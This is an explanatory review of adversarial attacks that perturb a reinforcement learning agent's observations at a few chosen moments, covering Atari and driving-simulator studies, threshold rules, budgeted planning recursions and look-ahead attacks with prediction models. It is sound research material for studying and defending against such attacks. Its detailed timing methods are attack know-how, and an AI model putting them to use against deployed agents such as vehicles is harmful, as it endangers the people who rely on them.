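# Planned and Learned Timing of Sparse Perturbations against Reinforcement Learning Agents

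## What does it mean to attack an agent at only a few moments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and control simulated robots. Small, carefully computed changes to a neural network's input can often change its output completely, and these agents share that weakness. An adversarial attack on a trained agent exploits it by altering what the agent observes, rather than the game or the road itself, so that the agent makes wrong decisions that cause the damage.

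An attack is sparse when the attacker interferes at only a small share of the moments in a run. Its success depends heavily on which moments those are, because most wrong decisions do little damage. A driver who twitches the wheel on an empty straight road recovers, while the same twitch beside a truck causes an accident. A simple attacker interferes whenever some score passes a fixed level. More elaborate attackers simulate the next few steps, optimise their timing under a limited attack budget, or train a second agent to pick the moments.

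### The vocabulary, in a game of Breakout

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball up into a wall of bricks. Breaking a brick scores points, missing the ball costs a life, and the game ends when the lives run out. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained the deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that learned from the screen image and the score, on Breakout and six other games.

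At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, here an image of the screen, and picks an *action*, such as moving the paddle left, moving it right or leaving it where it is. Mnih and colleagues let the agent choose only on every k-th video frame and repeated its last action in between, so one step covers several frames. The *state* is the full situation inside the game, and a single image does not contain all of it. For example, one frame of Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this example to explain the usual remedy, which is to feed the network several frames at once. Mnih and colleagues stacked the last four, each shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels. Papers on attacks often write $s_t$ for that stack and call it the state, so their formulas do not clearly separate state from observation.

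The *reward* $r_t$ is the change in score at step t. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, here a whole game, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

where T is the last step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The *policy* π is the rule that turns observations into actions, and π(s, a) is the probability it assigns to action a in state s. The *Q-value* of an action is the best average return still available after taking it:

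$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\right]$$

A DQN estimates a Q-value for each action and plays the action with the highest one. Some other agents instead estimate the *value* of a state, which is the expected return from that state without specifying an action.

Suppose the ball is dropping towards the left corner and the paddle can only just get there. Moving right instead of left would lose the life and any bricks it might still bring, so the Q-values of the two actions are far apart. While the ball is on its way up, the Q-values are all nearly equal because there is time to correct any mistake. An attacker with few chances therefore wants to act when the paddle can only just reach the ball.

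### How an attacker alters an observation

The victim is the trained agent under attack, and its policy is assumed to stay fixed during the attack. An observation perturbation is a small change δ that the attacker adds to the victim's observation s. The victim acts on s + δ, but the game continues from its true state. In Pong, for example, the victim may move the paddle the wrong way even though the ball's actual position has not changed. A limit on perturbation size restricts how much the attacker can change one observation. For images, size is usually measured as the largest change to any single pixel (the $L_\infty$ norm). The attack budget is a separate limit, normally on how many steps of an episode the attacker may perturb. The attack rate is the fraction of steps in the episode that the attacker perturbs.

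The perturbations themselves come from research on image classifiers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the network's loss J, a measure of its error on the label y:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

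where θ stands for the network's weights. Each shift is tiny, but a stack of four 84 × 84 frames has 28,224 inputs, and the shifts all push the loss the same way.

The basic iterative method of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeats that step at a smaller size and clips the image after each round so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Projected gradient descent uses the same update. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from many random points within the allowed range and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

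Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked instead for the smallest change that yields a label of the attacker's choosing. As the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes it, the attacker minimises

$$\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(0,\ \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t\right)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for label i, t is the wanted label, and the constant c sets how much hitting the label matters against staying close to the original. With an agent, the labels are actions, so the attacker can name the action the victim should take. That is the forced action.

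All of these methods need the network's gradient, so they require white-box access, meaning the attacker has the victim's architecture and weights. With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. A common workaround is to train a substitute network and compute perturbations against it, since these often fool other networks trained for the same task.

### From every frame to chosen frames

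The first attacks on trained agents did not select particular moments to perturb. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to every frame in four Atari games, against agents trained with three different algorithms. A game has no correct label to push the network away from, so they used the action the victim weighted most heavily, assuming that the victim plays well. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of ε = 0.001 cut the victim's score by half or more in many cases.

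A change that small vanishes when a computer rounds the image to ordinary 8-bit pixels, where one grey level is about 0.004. Huang and colleagues cite this to show how invisible the attack is. It also means that the attacker must change the numbers inside the victim's software, since an 8-bit video feed could not carry the change. Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew less about the victim, and who trained their own agents in the same game and computed the perturbations on those. The less the attacker knew about how the victim was trained, the weaker the attack became, but it still did significant harm in most games.

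Perturbing every frame can take a lot of computation. The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient per frame, but a Carlini-Wagner-style attack runs a whole optimisation for each image during play. The attacker may also have only brief access to the input, as when a car's camera sees paint on the road for a second or two. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also argue that an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be caught. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that the agent could then correct for the attack. Neither group ran a detector to test these claims.

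Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, made an early attempt to attack less often. Their victim played Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball back and forth, and they had trained it with A3C, an algorithm that learns a policy and an estimate of state values side by side. They kept ε at 0.001 and compared three schedules:

- Perturbing every tenth frame and leaving the others clean was not particularly effective.
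- Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames after it worked as well as the full attack. This saves computation but still alters every frame.
- Perturbing only when the victim's own value estimate passed 1.4 was very effective. The idea was to strike when the agent is close to scoring.

The comparison between the first and the last schedule is the telling one, because the counts nearly match: about 125 perturbed frames per episode on the fixed interval and about 120 under the value rule. With the number of attacks held almost constant, the choice of moments made the difference. The evidence is one game and one training algorithm, so it is an indication and no more. (Sun and colleagues later attached the figure of about 120 to the fixed interval, which makes that schedule look better than it was.)

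### The strategically-timed attack

Lin and colleagues gave the idea its best-known form. They wrote down the full problem of choosing which steps to attack under a cap, judged it too hard to solve directly, and settled for a threshold rule, which attacks whenever a score computed at the current step passes a fixed value. Their score is the gap between the victim's most and least preferred actions:

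$$c(s_t) = \max_{a} \pi(s_t, a) - \min_{a} \pi(s_t, a)$$

The attacker perturbs step t if and only if $c(s_t) \geq \beta$, where β is a threshold chosen beforehand. The reasoning is that a well-trained agent spreads its probability evenly when the choice hardly matters and concentrates it when one action is critical. In a made-up Breakout example, when the ball is about to pass the paddle, the policy might give 0.90 to moving left and 0.02 to moving right, so c = 0.88. When the ball is high on the screen, the probabilities might range from 0.30 to 0.36, so c = 0.06. With β = 0.5, the attacker perturbs the first step and skips the second.

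A DQN outputs Q-values where the formula wants probabilities, so Lin and colleagues first convert them with the softmax function, which exponentiates each value and divides by the total:

$$c(s_t) = \max_{a} \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s_t,a_k)/T}} - \min_{a} \frac{e^{Q(s_t,a)/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{Q(s_t,a_k)/T}}$$

Here T is a temperature, set to 1, rather than the last step. At each attacked step, the attack uses the Carlini-Wagner method to force the victim's least preferred action, and stops optimising once the largest pixel change falls below 0.007, just under two grey levels. The whole method requires white-box access.

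In their Pong example, the rule does not attack at step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle and a perturbation has no effect on the reward. It attacks at step 84, when the ball is close, and the paddle moves down instead of up and misses. Across five games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command), with victims trained by DQN and A3C, they varied β to find the lowest attack rate that hurt the victim as much as perturbing every step. That rate averaged about 25% of steps. The DQN victims were more vulnerable than the A3C victims in most of the games, though not in Pong.

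That 25% has since become the figure to beat, but it does not carry over well to other settings. Breakout was not among the five games, and when Sun and colleagues ran the threshold rule against A3C victims, it needed only 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, with minimum counts of 6 and 5 attacked steps. The counts are also hard to compare between papers, because the stretches of play differ in length. If the percentage and the minimum for Pong describe the same runs, Sun and colleagues' stretch was about 67 steps long, which looks more like one rally than one game. Kos and Song perturbed every tenth frame 125 times, so their episodes ran to roughly 1,250 frames.

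### Two complaints about the threshold rule

Sun and colleagues object that the score measures only how strongly the victim prefers an action at the current step, while the attacker cares about what happens several steps later. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, they found that the threshold rule tended to attack while the car was going straight. The victim earned a lot of reward there, so its preferences were strong, but a wrong turn of the wheel was not critical. The rule needed about 80 attacked steps in a 400-step episode to do the damage they wanted. The formula also needs a finite list of actions, and their original driver could pick any angle between −1 and 1, so they had to train a special victim that chose among seven steering positions.

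They also complain that the attacker cannot set the number of attacks. The threshold β fixes how high the score must be, but how often the victim's scores reach it depends on the victim, the game and the attack itself, since every successful attack changes the rest of the episode. For a DQN it also depends on the scale of the rewards. With two actions whose Q-values differ by d, and temperature 1, the score is tanh(d/2), so a difference of one point gives 0.46 and a difference of five gives 0.99. In practice the attacker tries several values of β and measures the attack rate each one produces. The attacker could stop after, say, five attacks, but these would fall on the first five moments that pass the threshold, which may not be the five that do the most damage.

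## Why is choosing the moments a planning problem?

An attacker who wants the five most damaging moments of an episode, rather than the first five that pass a threshold, has to compare whole schedules of attacks. Sun and colleagues state this goal as an optimisation problem. Each step t gets a switch $k_t$, which is 1 if the attacker perturbs that step and 0 if not, so the victim observes $s_t + k_t\delta_t$. The attacker looks for the switches and perturbations that solve

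$$\min_{k,\,\delta}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi(s_t + k_t\delta_t)}\left[\gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad k_t \in \{0,1\},\ \ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} k_t \leq N$$

The sum is the victim's expected return over an episode of T steps, numbered from 0. N is the attack budget, which Sun and colleagues want to be far smaller than T.

The version that Lin and colleagues had judged too hard to solve three years earlier is almost the same. They called it a mixed integer program, because the switches are whole numbers while the perturbations vary continuously, and they noted that its size grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Neither formula puts a limit on $\delta_t$. Perturbation size comes in later, through the method that computes each perturbation. (The word "budget" also has other meanings in this literature: *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action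 Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) uses it for the size of each single perturbation, and some attackers have a total size to spread over several steps.)

The number of possible schedules is large even for a small budget. Sun and colleagues' driving episodes last 400 steps, and an attacker with a budget of five can choose the five steps in

$$\binom{400}{5} = 83{,}218{,}600{,}080 \approx 8.3 \times 10^{10}$$

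ways. Simulating a thousand episodes per second, it would take more than two and a half years to try them all. The attacker must also pick a forced action at each attacked step. With seven steering positions there are six wrong ones each time, which multiplies the count by $6^5 = 7{,}776$.

Even the best list of five steps, if fixed in advance, would be a poor plan in a game that involves chance, because it cannot adapt to what happens. Suppose a Breakout ball may bounce left or right after hitting a brick, and only the left bounce puts the victim in difficulty. An attacker who watches the game can attack when the ball goes left and save the attack when it goes right.

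*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) studies the two cases from the side of a planner whose adversary, called Nature, can change the environment's probabilities and rewards only a limited number of times. If Nature must fix its changes in advance, finding the planner's best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. If Nature decides as the run unfolds, the best policy can be found by working backwards from the last step, so the more flexible adversary is easier to analyse. An attacker on a trained agent is in a similar position to Nature, and needs a timing rule that depends on the current situation.

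### Splitting "when" from "how"

Lin and colleagues divided the problem into "when to attack", which determines the switches, and "how to attack", which determines the perturbations. Sun and colleagues kept this division. It makes the problem much easier because existing methods for fooling image classifiers can handle the "how" part one observation at a time.

Choosing when to attack separately from how to attack can weaken the attack, because the best moment depends on what the attacker can make the victim do there. Suppose an attacker can attack only once. At step 10, the victim's least preferred action would lose it 3 points. At step 20, its least preferred action would lose it only 2 points, but another wrong action would lose it 8. If the attacker always forces the least preferred action, as Lin and colleagues do, it will choose step 10, and the victim will lose 3 points instead of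 8. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the moment and the forced action together, leaving only the pixel changes to be worked out separately.

That arrangement works if the attacker can always produce the forced action. Sun and colleagues rely on the Carlini-Wagner method, which they describe as succeeding on every input. But the method sets no hard limit on perturbation size, so some forced actions may require larger perturbations than a strict limit would allow. Under such a limit, an attacker who picks moments without checking for this may waste attacks on observations where the victim does not change its action.

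There is some evidence that the choice of perturbation and the choice of moment interact. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who sees a stream of images and may perturb only a few of them. The attacker has no access to the target classifier, so it computes the perturbations on a substitute network. In some experiments, the fast gradient sign method fooled the target more often than projected gradient descent, which is normally the stronger attack. This is probably because the attacker also chooses images by how promising they look on the substitute, and a stronger attack on the substitute can make this a worse guide to which images will fool the target. The victims were image classifiers, so the result does not carry over directly to agents, but it suggests that improving the perturbations alone can make the choice of moments worse.

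### A fixed victim becomes part of the environment

The standard model for a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, so a decision maker who knows the current state can ignore what came before.

A game is an MDP for the victim. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed that it is also an MDP for the attacker, as long as the victim's policy stays fixed. At each step the attacker sees the true state s and chooses a perturbed state $\bar{s}$ within distance ε of it. The victim picks its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \bar{s})$, and the game moves on from s. Averaging over the victim's possible actions gives the rule for the next state s' and the attacker's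 reward:

$$\bar{P}(s' \mid s, \bar{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar{s})\, P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \bar{r}(s, \bar{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \bar{s})\, r(s, a)$$

P is the game's own rule for the next state. The victim's policy enters both formulas as fixed numbers, like the physics of the ball. The attacker's "action" is the perturbed state, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's.

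An attacker who knows the game and the victim's policy can therefore compute an optimal attack with ordinary planning methods. An attacker who knows neither can train an attack policy by reinforcement learning, observing only the states and rewards. Russo and Proutiere trained such policies in five environments, including Pong, pole balancing and a simulated lunar landing, and the resulting attacks did more damage than gradient-based ones.

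Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built on the same idea in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. In one example, the victim moves on a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. It follows the optimal policy, which is stored in a table rather than a neural network. The attacker can only shift the victim's observed position by one cell, but this is enough to send the victim into a trap repeatedly, so its total reward falls without limit. The researchers also trained attackers against simulated robots. An earlier strong attack had made the robots stop moving, while the learned attacker made them run in the wrong direction and collect a large negative reward.

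These attackers can perturb any number of steps, so they don't need to plan when to attack. The true state is always an allowed choice for $\bar{s}$, so an attacker can leave a step alone when a perturbation would not help, but doing so doesn't give it more perturbations to use later.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to attackers who can also change the game's state, the victim's action or its reward. Each manipulation must come from an allowed set, which depends only on what has happened within the current time step, so the attacker can attack optimally without remembering earlier steps. This no longer holds when the number of attacked steps is capped, because what is allowed then depends on how many steps the attacker has already attacked.

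### Why the remaining budget belongs in the state

Two runs of Breakout can reach the same screen at the same step, one with three attacks left and the other with none. The attacker's options differ between the runs, and so does the damage still to come. The screen doesn't show how many attacks remain, so the attacker's problem is not an MDP over screens.

Expanding the attacker's state to the pair (s, b), where b is the remaining budget, fixes this. Each perturbation reduces b by one, waiting leaves b unchanged, and at b = 0 the attacker can only wait. In an episode of fixed length, the attacker also needs to know how many steps remain, because attacks left over at the end are worth nothing.

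Mannor and colleagues use the same construction, in which the planner and Nature both track how many changes Nature has left. The textbook-style introduction *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes it as a stack of copies of the state space, one for each level of the budget. Each change moves the process to the next copy, and the process stays in the last one once the budget runs out.

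The extra computation is modest. With a budget of five there are six copies, so the table of states is six times as large. The computing time of Mannor and colleagues' algorithm grows in proportion to the number of changes allowed. The main obstacle is the number of game states, since nobody can tabulate every possible stack of four screens. An attacker can instead train a policy with the victim as part of the environment, but this may become intractable when the state space is large, according to the abstract of *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*

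Not every method gives the attacker its remaining budget as an input. Sun and colleagues trained one attacker whose only input is $s_t$, while a separate counter blocks further attacks once the budget runs out. This attacker cannot be more selective with its last attack than with its first, unless the screen happens to reveal how many it has used.

### What an attack is worth if the attacker saves it

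A simplified case shows how the remaining budget should affect the decision to attack. Let $D_t$ be the amount by which the victim's expected return falls if the attacker forces the most harmful action at step $t$. Suppose the attacker sees $D_t$ before deciding but knows only the probabilities of later values. Suppose also that attacking at one step does not change those later values.

Let $W_b(t)$ be the best expected damage from step t onwards with b attacks left, calculated before the attacker sees $D_t$. There are two choices at step t. Attacking yields $D_t$ now and leaves b − 1 attacks for the rest of the episode. Waiting yields nothing now and leaves all b. The attacker takes the better one, so

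$$W_b(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left\{D_t + W_{b-1}(t+1),\ \ W_b(t+1)\right\}\right]$$

with $W_0(t) = 0$, and $W_b = 0$ after the last step. Moving one term across gives the timing rule. The attacker should perturb step t if and only if

$$D_t \ \geq\ W_b(t+1) - W_{b-1}(t+1)$$

The right-hand side is the later damage that the attacker expects to give up by using an attack now. The rule still compares the current step with a threshold, but the threshold depends on how many steps and attacks are left.

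Suppose an episode has three steps, and at each step, independently, an attack does 10 damage with probability 0.2 and 2 damage otherwise. An attacker who can attack only once and does so at the first step expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 damage.

A fixed threshold can do better. If it is set between 2 and 10, the attacker strikes only at a 10. The chance that at least one 10 appears in three steps is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, so the expected damage is 4.88. No other fixed threshold beats this, since a threshold of 2 or lower makes the attacker strike at the first step.

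The attacker finds the best rule by working backwards. At step 3 there is nothing to save the attack for, so the threshold is 0 and $W_1(3) = 3.6$. At step 2 the threshold is 3.6, the value of saving the attack. The attacker takes a 10 and passes up a 2, which gives $W_1(2)$ = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.6 = 4.88. (This equals the value of the fixed threshold only by coincidence.) At step 1 the threshold is therefore 4.88, and $W_1(1)$ = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4.88 = 5.904.

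The moving threshold yields 21% more than the best fixed one, and the whole gain comes from the last step. In 51.2% of episodes no 10 appears, and an attacker with the best fixed threshold never attacks. The moving threshold drops to 0 at the last step, so the attacker using it still collects a 2. In this example that attacker does as well as one who knew all three offers in advance, but only because there are two possible values. With more values, the attacker would sometimes take a good offer just before a better one.

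With two attacks left, the same calculation gives $W_2(3) = 3.6$, since only one step remains, and $W_2(2) = 7.2$, since the attacker can use both remaining steps. The threshold at step 1 is 7.2 − 4.88 = 2.32.

| Step | Threshold with one attack left | Threshold with two attacks left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.88 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

An offer of 3 at step 1 would be worth taking with two attacks left but not with one. With two attacks, planning yields an expected damage of 8.736. The best fixed threshold is 2 or lower, which means attacking at the first two steps, and it yields 7.2. An attacker using a fixed threshold therefore has to choose a new one for each attack budget, and still does less damage than one who plans.

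The fixed thresholds here apply to the true damage, an advantage that real ones lack. Lin and colleagues' score is only a proxy for damage, so a real threshold rule can choose worse moments both because its threshold is fixed and because its score is inexact.

### The same problem in a warehouse

Economists and operations researchers know this recursion well. Lin, Lu and Yao (2007), in *The Stochastic Knapsack Revisited*, study a computer maker that has to sell off machines returned from corporate leases before a deadline. Offers arrive at different prices, and the seller must accept or refuse each one on the spot. For offers of one machine each, the seller should accept a price p in period n with d machines left if

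$$p \ \geq\ V(n+1, d) - V(n+1, d-1)$$

where V is the best expected revenue still to come. The attacker's rule is the same with damage in place of price and attacks in place of machines.

Lin, Lu and Yao draw on two general properties of the solution. The acceptance price falls as the deadline approaches, and it is lower when the seller has more machines left. Both properties appear in the three-step example. These results assume that the distribution of offered prices stays the same over time, which would poorly describe a game where danger builds up as the ball falls. Lu (2018), in *Heuristic Policies for Stochastic Knapsack Problem with Time-Varying Random Demand*, shows that the properties still hold when the distribution changes between periods.

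The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows how likely each level of damage is. Mladenovic and colleagues drop that assumption. Their attacker knows only how many items will come and that they arrive in random order. This makes the task a version of the secretary problem, where an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must hire or reject each on the spot. The attacker first watches part of the stream without attacking and records the k highest values, where k is the number of attacks. It then attacks any item that beats the lowest value on the list, updating the list each time.

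They prove that, for long streams, this method with two attacks collects on average at least 42.7% of what an attacker with full hindsight would collect with the same number. The figure is 45.7% for three attacks and 47.7% for four. These guarantees hold for any set of values, so an attacker who knows the distribution can expect to do better. They also note that the methods of Lin and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues need several passes over the data, for instance to tune a threshold, while a real attacker may get only one.

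Their model fits games badly for two reasons. Dangerous moments in Pong do not come in random order, since they recur each time the ball returns to the victim's side. A wrong move in a game also changes what follows, whereas perturbing one image in a stream has no effect on the next image.

### When one attack achieves nothing alone

This second difference is more serious. Suppose the ball will reach the paddle in two steps, the victim will miss only if it moves the wrong way at both, and a miss loses it 5 points. If the attacker perturbs only step 1, the victim corrects its mistake at step 2. If the attacker perturbs only step 2, the paddle is already close enough to hit the ball. Neither attack does any damage on its own, so an attacker who scores each step by the damage a single attack there would do, and attacks only when the score exceeds some positive threshold, never attacks. An attacker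 who perturbs both steps makes the victim lose 5 points.

The example is simplified but plausible, as Sun and colleagues found that they needed to attack at least two steps to make the paddle miss in Pong and Breakout. In this example, the strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues would never start against a DQN with accurate Q-values. Q-values assume the best possible play afterwards, so both moves at step 1 would have the same value and the attack's score would be zero. In practice, the estimates are imperfect, and an A3C victim may strongly prefer one move even when both are equally good. The score can therefore still pass the threshold, but for reasons that have little to do with how much damage the attack would do.

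The recursion can handle this if it keeps track of the game state and does not treat damage as a separate offer at each step. Let $V_b(t, s)$ be the lowest expected return to which the attacker can hold the victim from state s at step t, with b attacks left. If the attacker can force any action a′, then

$$V_b(t,s) = \min\left\{\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma V_b(t+1, s')\right],\ \ \min_{a'}\, \mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a') + \gamma V_{b-1}(t+1, s')\right]\right\}$$

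The left-hand option is to wait and the right-hand option is to attack. When b = 0, the attacker can only wait, so $V_0$ is the victim's ordinary value.

If we ignore discounting and count only the possible miss, a miss gives a return of −5 and a save gives 0. With two attacks left at step 1, waiting leads to a return of 0, because one attack at step 2 cannot cause a miss. Attacking puts the paddle out of position and leaves one attack, which can force a second wrong move and bring the return down to −5. The attacker should therefore attack at step 1, even though that attack does no immediate damage. With only one attack left, both options lead to 0, so attacking has no benefit.

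The warehouse pattern, in which each additional machine was worth no more than the one before it, does not hold here either. The first attack in the budget is worth nothing and the second is worth 5 points. The attacker is like a seller with an order for two machines that must be filled completely or not at all. When orders come in arbitrary sizes, Lu can no longer establish the simple properties and derives bounds on the value instead.

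To judge the first wrong move, an attacker must work out where the ball and the paddle will be after the second, which requires some way of predicting the game.

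## How does an attacker choose a moment by simulating the next few steps?

An attacker can look ahead with a prediction model, a learned function that takes the current state and an action and returns the next state. The attacker feeds each predicted state back into the model to simulate several steps, and can test wrong moves this way before forcing the agent to make any of them in the real game. The first such attack simulated dozens of steps, which made its predictions unreliable in some games, while its best-known successor simulates two or three.

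### The enchanting attack

Lin and colleagues introduced the enchanting attack alongside their strategically-timed attack. The attacker picks a target state, for example one in which a self-driving car hits a certain obstacle, and tries to lead the victim there in H steps. The attack perturbs every observation on the way, so it doesn't choose when to perturb, but it is relevant to timing because it simulates later steps instead of scoring the current one.

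At each step of the game, the attacker does the following:

1. Draw 2,000 random action sequences, each H steps long.
2. Run each sequence through a video prediction model, which generates the screen image expected at the end.
3. Rank the sequences by the distance between that image and the target image, keep the best 400, shift the sampling probabilities towards them, and draw again. This search is called the cross-entropy method, and it appears to run for five rounds.
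4. Take the sequence that ends closest to the target and force only its first action, using the Carlini-Wagner method.
5. Plan again from the new state, in case the perturbation failed.

Five rounds produce 10,000 sequences per step. With H = 40 and a model that predicts one frame at a time, the attacker generates up to 400,000 frames per move.

To avoid picking targets by hand, Lin and colleagues let the victim play up to some point, saved the game, took H random actions, and used the resulting screen as the target. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack, repeating this from ten starting points per game with H from 1 to 120. For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the prediction model was less accurate.

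The 70% success rate is hard to interpret. An attack counted as successful if the final screen was within a fixed distance of the target screen, but Lin and colleagues don't report how often the victim would have come that close without any attack. Most of the screen may not change much in a few steps. A random target also may not be bad for the victim, so the test measures how well the attacker can steer the victim but not how much damage this does.

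### Why long predictions go wrong

The prediction model followed *Action-Conditional Video Prediction using Deep Networks in Atari Games*, in which Oh, Guo and colleagues (2015) trained neural networks to generate the next screen from the previous ones and the player's action. Depending on the game, the predictions looked reasonable for 30 to 500 steps. But the networks had trouble with small objects such as the bullets in Space Invaders, because missing a bullet adds very little to the error summed over the whole image. They also couldn't predict which side the next object in Seaquest would appear from.

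Small errors matter because each prediction becomes the input to the next. In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, a network misplaced the player's character by one or two pixels. The real character had reached a crossroads, but the predicted one was still in a corridor. When the player moved up, the real character turned and the predicted one kept moving right. Within a few steps the predicted frames were entirely different from the real ones.

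*Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a rough formula for how fast such errors can grow. Suppose each single prediction is off by at most ε, and one step can stretch the difference between two states by at most a factor L, where L is greater than 1. The error after H steps can then grow roughly like

$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H}{L-1}$$

With L = 1.2, this bound is about 850 times larger at 40 steps than at 3, though many systems behave better than this worst case.

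Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how prediction error grows in simulated systems whose stability they could set. In stable systems, where disturbances die out, the error soon levelled off. It grew quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable systems it diverged too fast to plot. An attacker's predictions are therefore probably least reliable at the moments worth attacking, when a small difference in the victim's action leads to a very different outcome.

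Searching over many sequences adds another problem, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls model exploitation. An attacker who compares 10,000 simulated futures and keeps the best may choose one that looks good only because the model mispredicted it. Replanning after every step limits the harm, because each new plan starts from the real screen.

### The critical point attack

Sun and colleagues' critical point attack also simulates the future, but over a much shorter span and with no target state to reach. At each step, the attacker predicts what will happen if it leaves the victim alone and what would happen if it forced different short bursts of actions. It attacks only if one of those bursts would change the predicted future enough.

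The attacker fixes two numbers in advance: N, the number of consecutive steps in a burst, and M, the number of steps to simulate, which must be at least N. (Sun and colleagues also use N for the attack budget of a whole episode. Here it means the length of one burst.) The attack then works as follows:

1. Before the attack, collect states and actions from the game and train a prediction model $\mathcal{P}$ to minimise the squared error of the next state.
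2. At step t, compute a baseline. The victim's policy picks an action for the current state, $\mathcal{P}$ predicts the next state, and the two alternate until they reach $s_{t+M}$.
3. List the possible sequences of N forced actions. For each one, start again from $s_t$, apply the forced actions for N steps, and let the victim's policy choose the remaining M − N actions. The result is $s'_{t+M}$.
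4. Score each sequence by how far it moves the outcome away from the baseline:

$$\mathrm{DAM} = \left|T(s'_{t+M}) - T(s_{t+M})\right|$$

5. If a score exceeds a threshold Δ, perturb the next N observations to force that sequence. Otherwise wait, and repeat the whole procedure at step t + 1.

DAM stands for danger awareness metric. The attacker writes the function T by hand for each task, and T scores how dangerous a state is as a single number. Sun and colleagues describe the attacker as choosing the most damaging sequence, but their pseudocode seems to return the first one whose DAM passes the threshold Δ.

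This procedure can handle a victim that misses the ball only after two wrong moves in a row. With N = 2, the attacker scores both moves together, so it detects damage that neither move causes alone. The recursion for the best attack requires the value of every later state. The critical point attack stops the recursion after M steps and uses T in place of the values beyond that point.

The rule still uses a fixed threshold, Δ, but applies it to a predicted outcome instead of the victim's current preferences. The rule does not depend on the remaining budget, so an attacker with one burst left still uses it at the first step that passes Δ.

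The absolute value causes a smaller problem, because it makes the score measure change rather than harm. Suppose T is a car's distance from the centre of the road. If the victim is about to drift to the edge, a forced turn that brings the car back to the centre would score as highly as one that sends a centred car to the edge.

### One step of a car race

In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, the victim receives sensor readings such as its speed and its distance from the centre of the road, and chooses a steering angle between −1 and 1. Sun and colleagues defined T as the distance from the centre. They set N = 1 because a single wrong turn could cause a collision, and M = 3 because its effect usually takes a couple of steps to show. At every step the attacker tries 200 steering angles spaced 0.01 apart.

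Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the car is entering a corner and the model predicts that it will be 0.05 from the centre in three steps if the attacker does nothing. Forcing an angle of 0.1 would put it at 0.12, for a score of 0.07. Forcing a full turn would put it at 0.95, for a score of 0.90. This exceeds Δ = 0.82, so the attacker forces the full turn. On a straight road, the victim might correct most of the same turn in the two steps it has left and end up at 0.40, for a score of 0.35, and the attacker would wait.

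In Sun and colleagues' illustration, no angle passes the threshold at step 36, but one does at step 64 because the model predicts serious damage at step 67.

The baseline takes 3 calls to the prediction model and the 200 candidates take 600. The attacker also runs the victim's network 403 times, because the victim chooses all three baseline actions and the last two actions of each candidate. An attacker can process the candidates side by side, so this load is manageable. It grows quickly with N, though, since k possible actions give $k^N$ sequences:

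| Setting | Sequences per step | Prediction model calls per step |
|---|---|---|
| Six actions, N = 2, M = 2 | 36 | 74 |
| 200 angles, N = 1, M = 3 | 200 | 603 |
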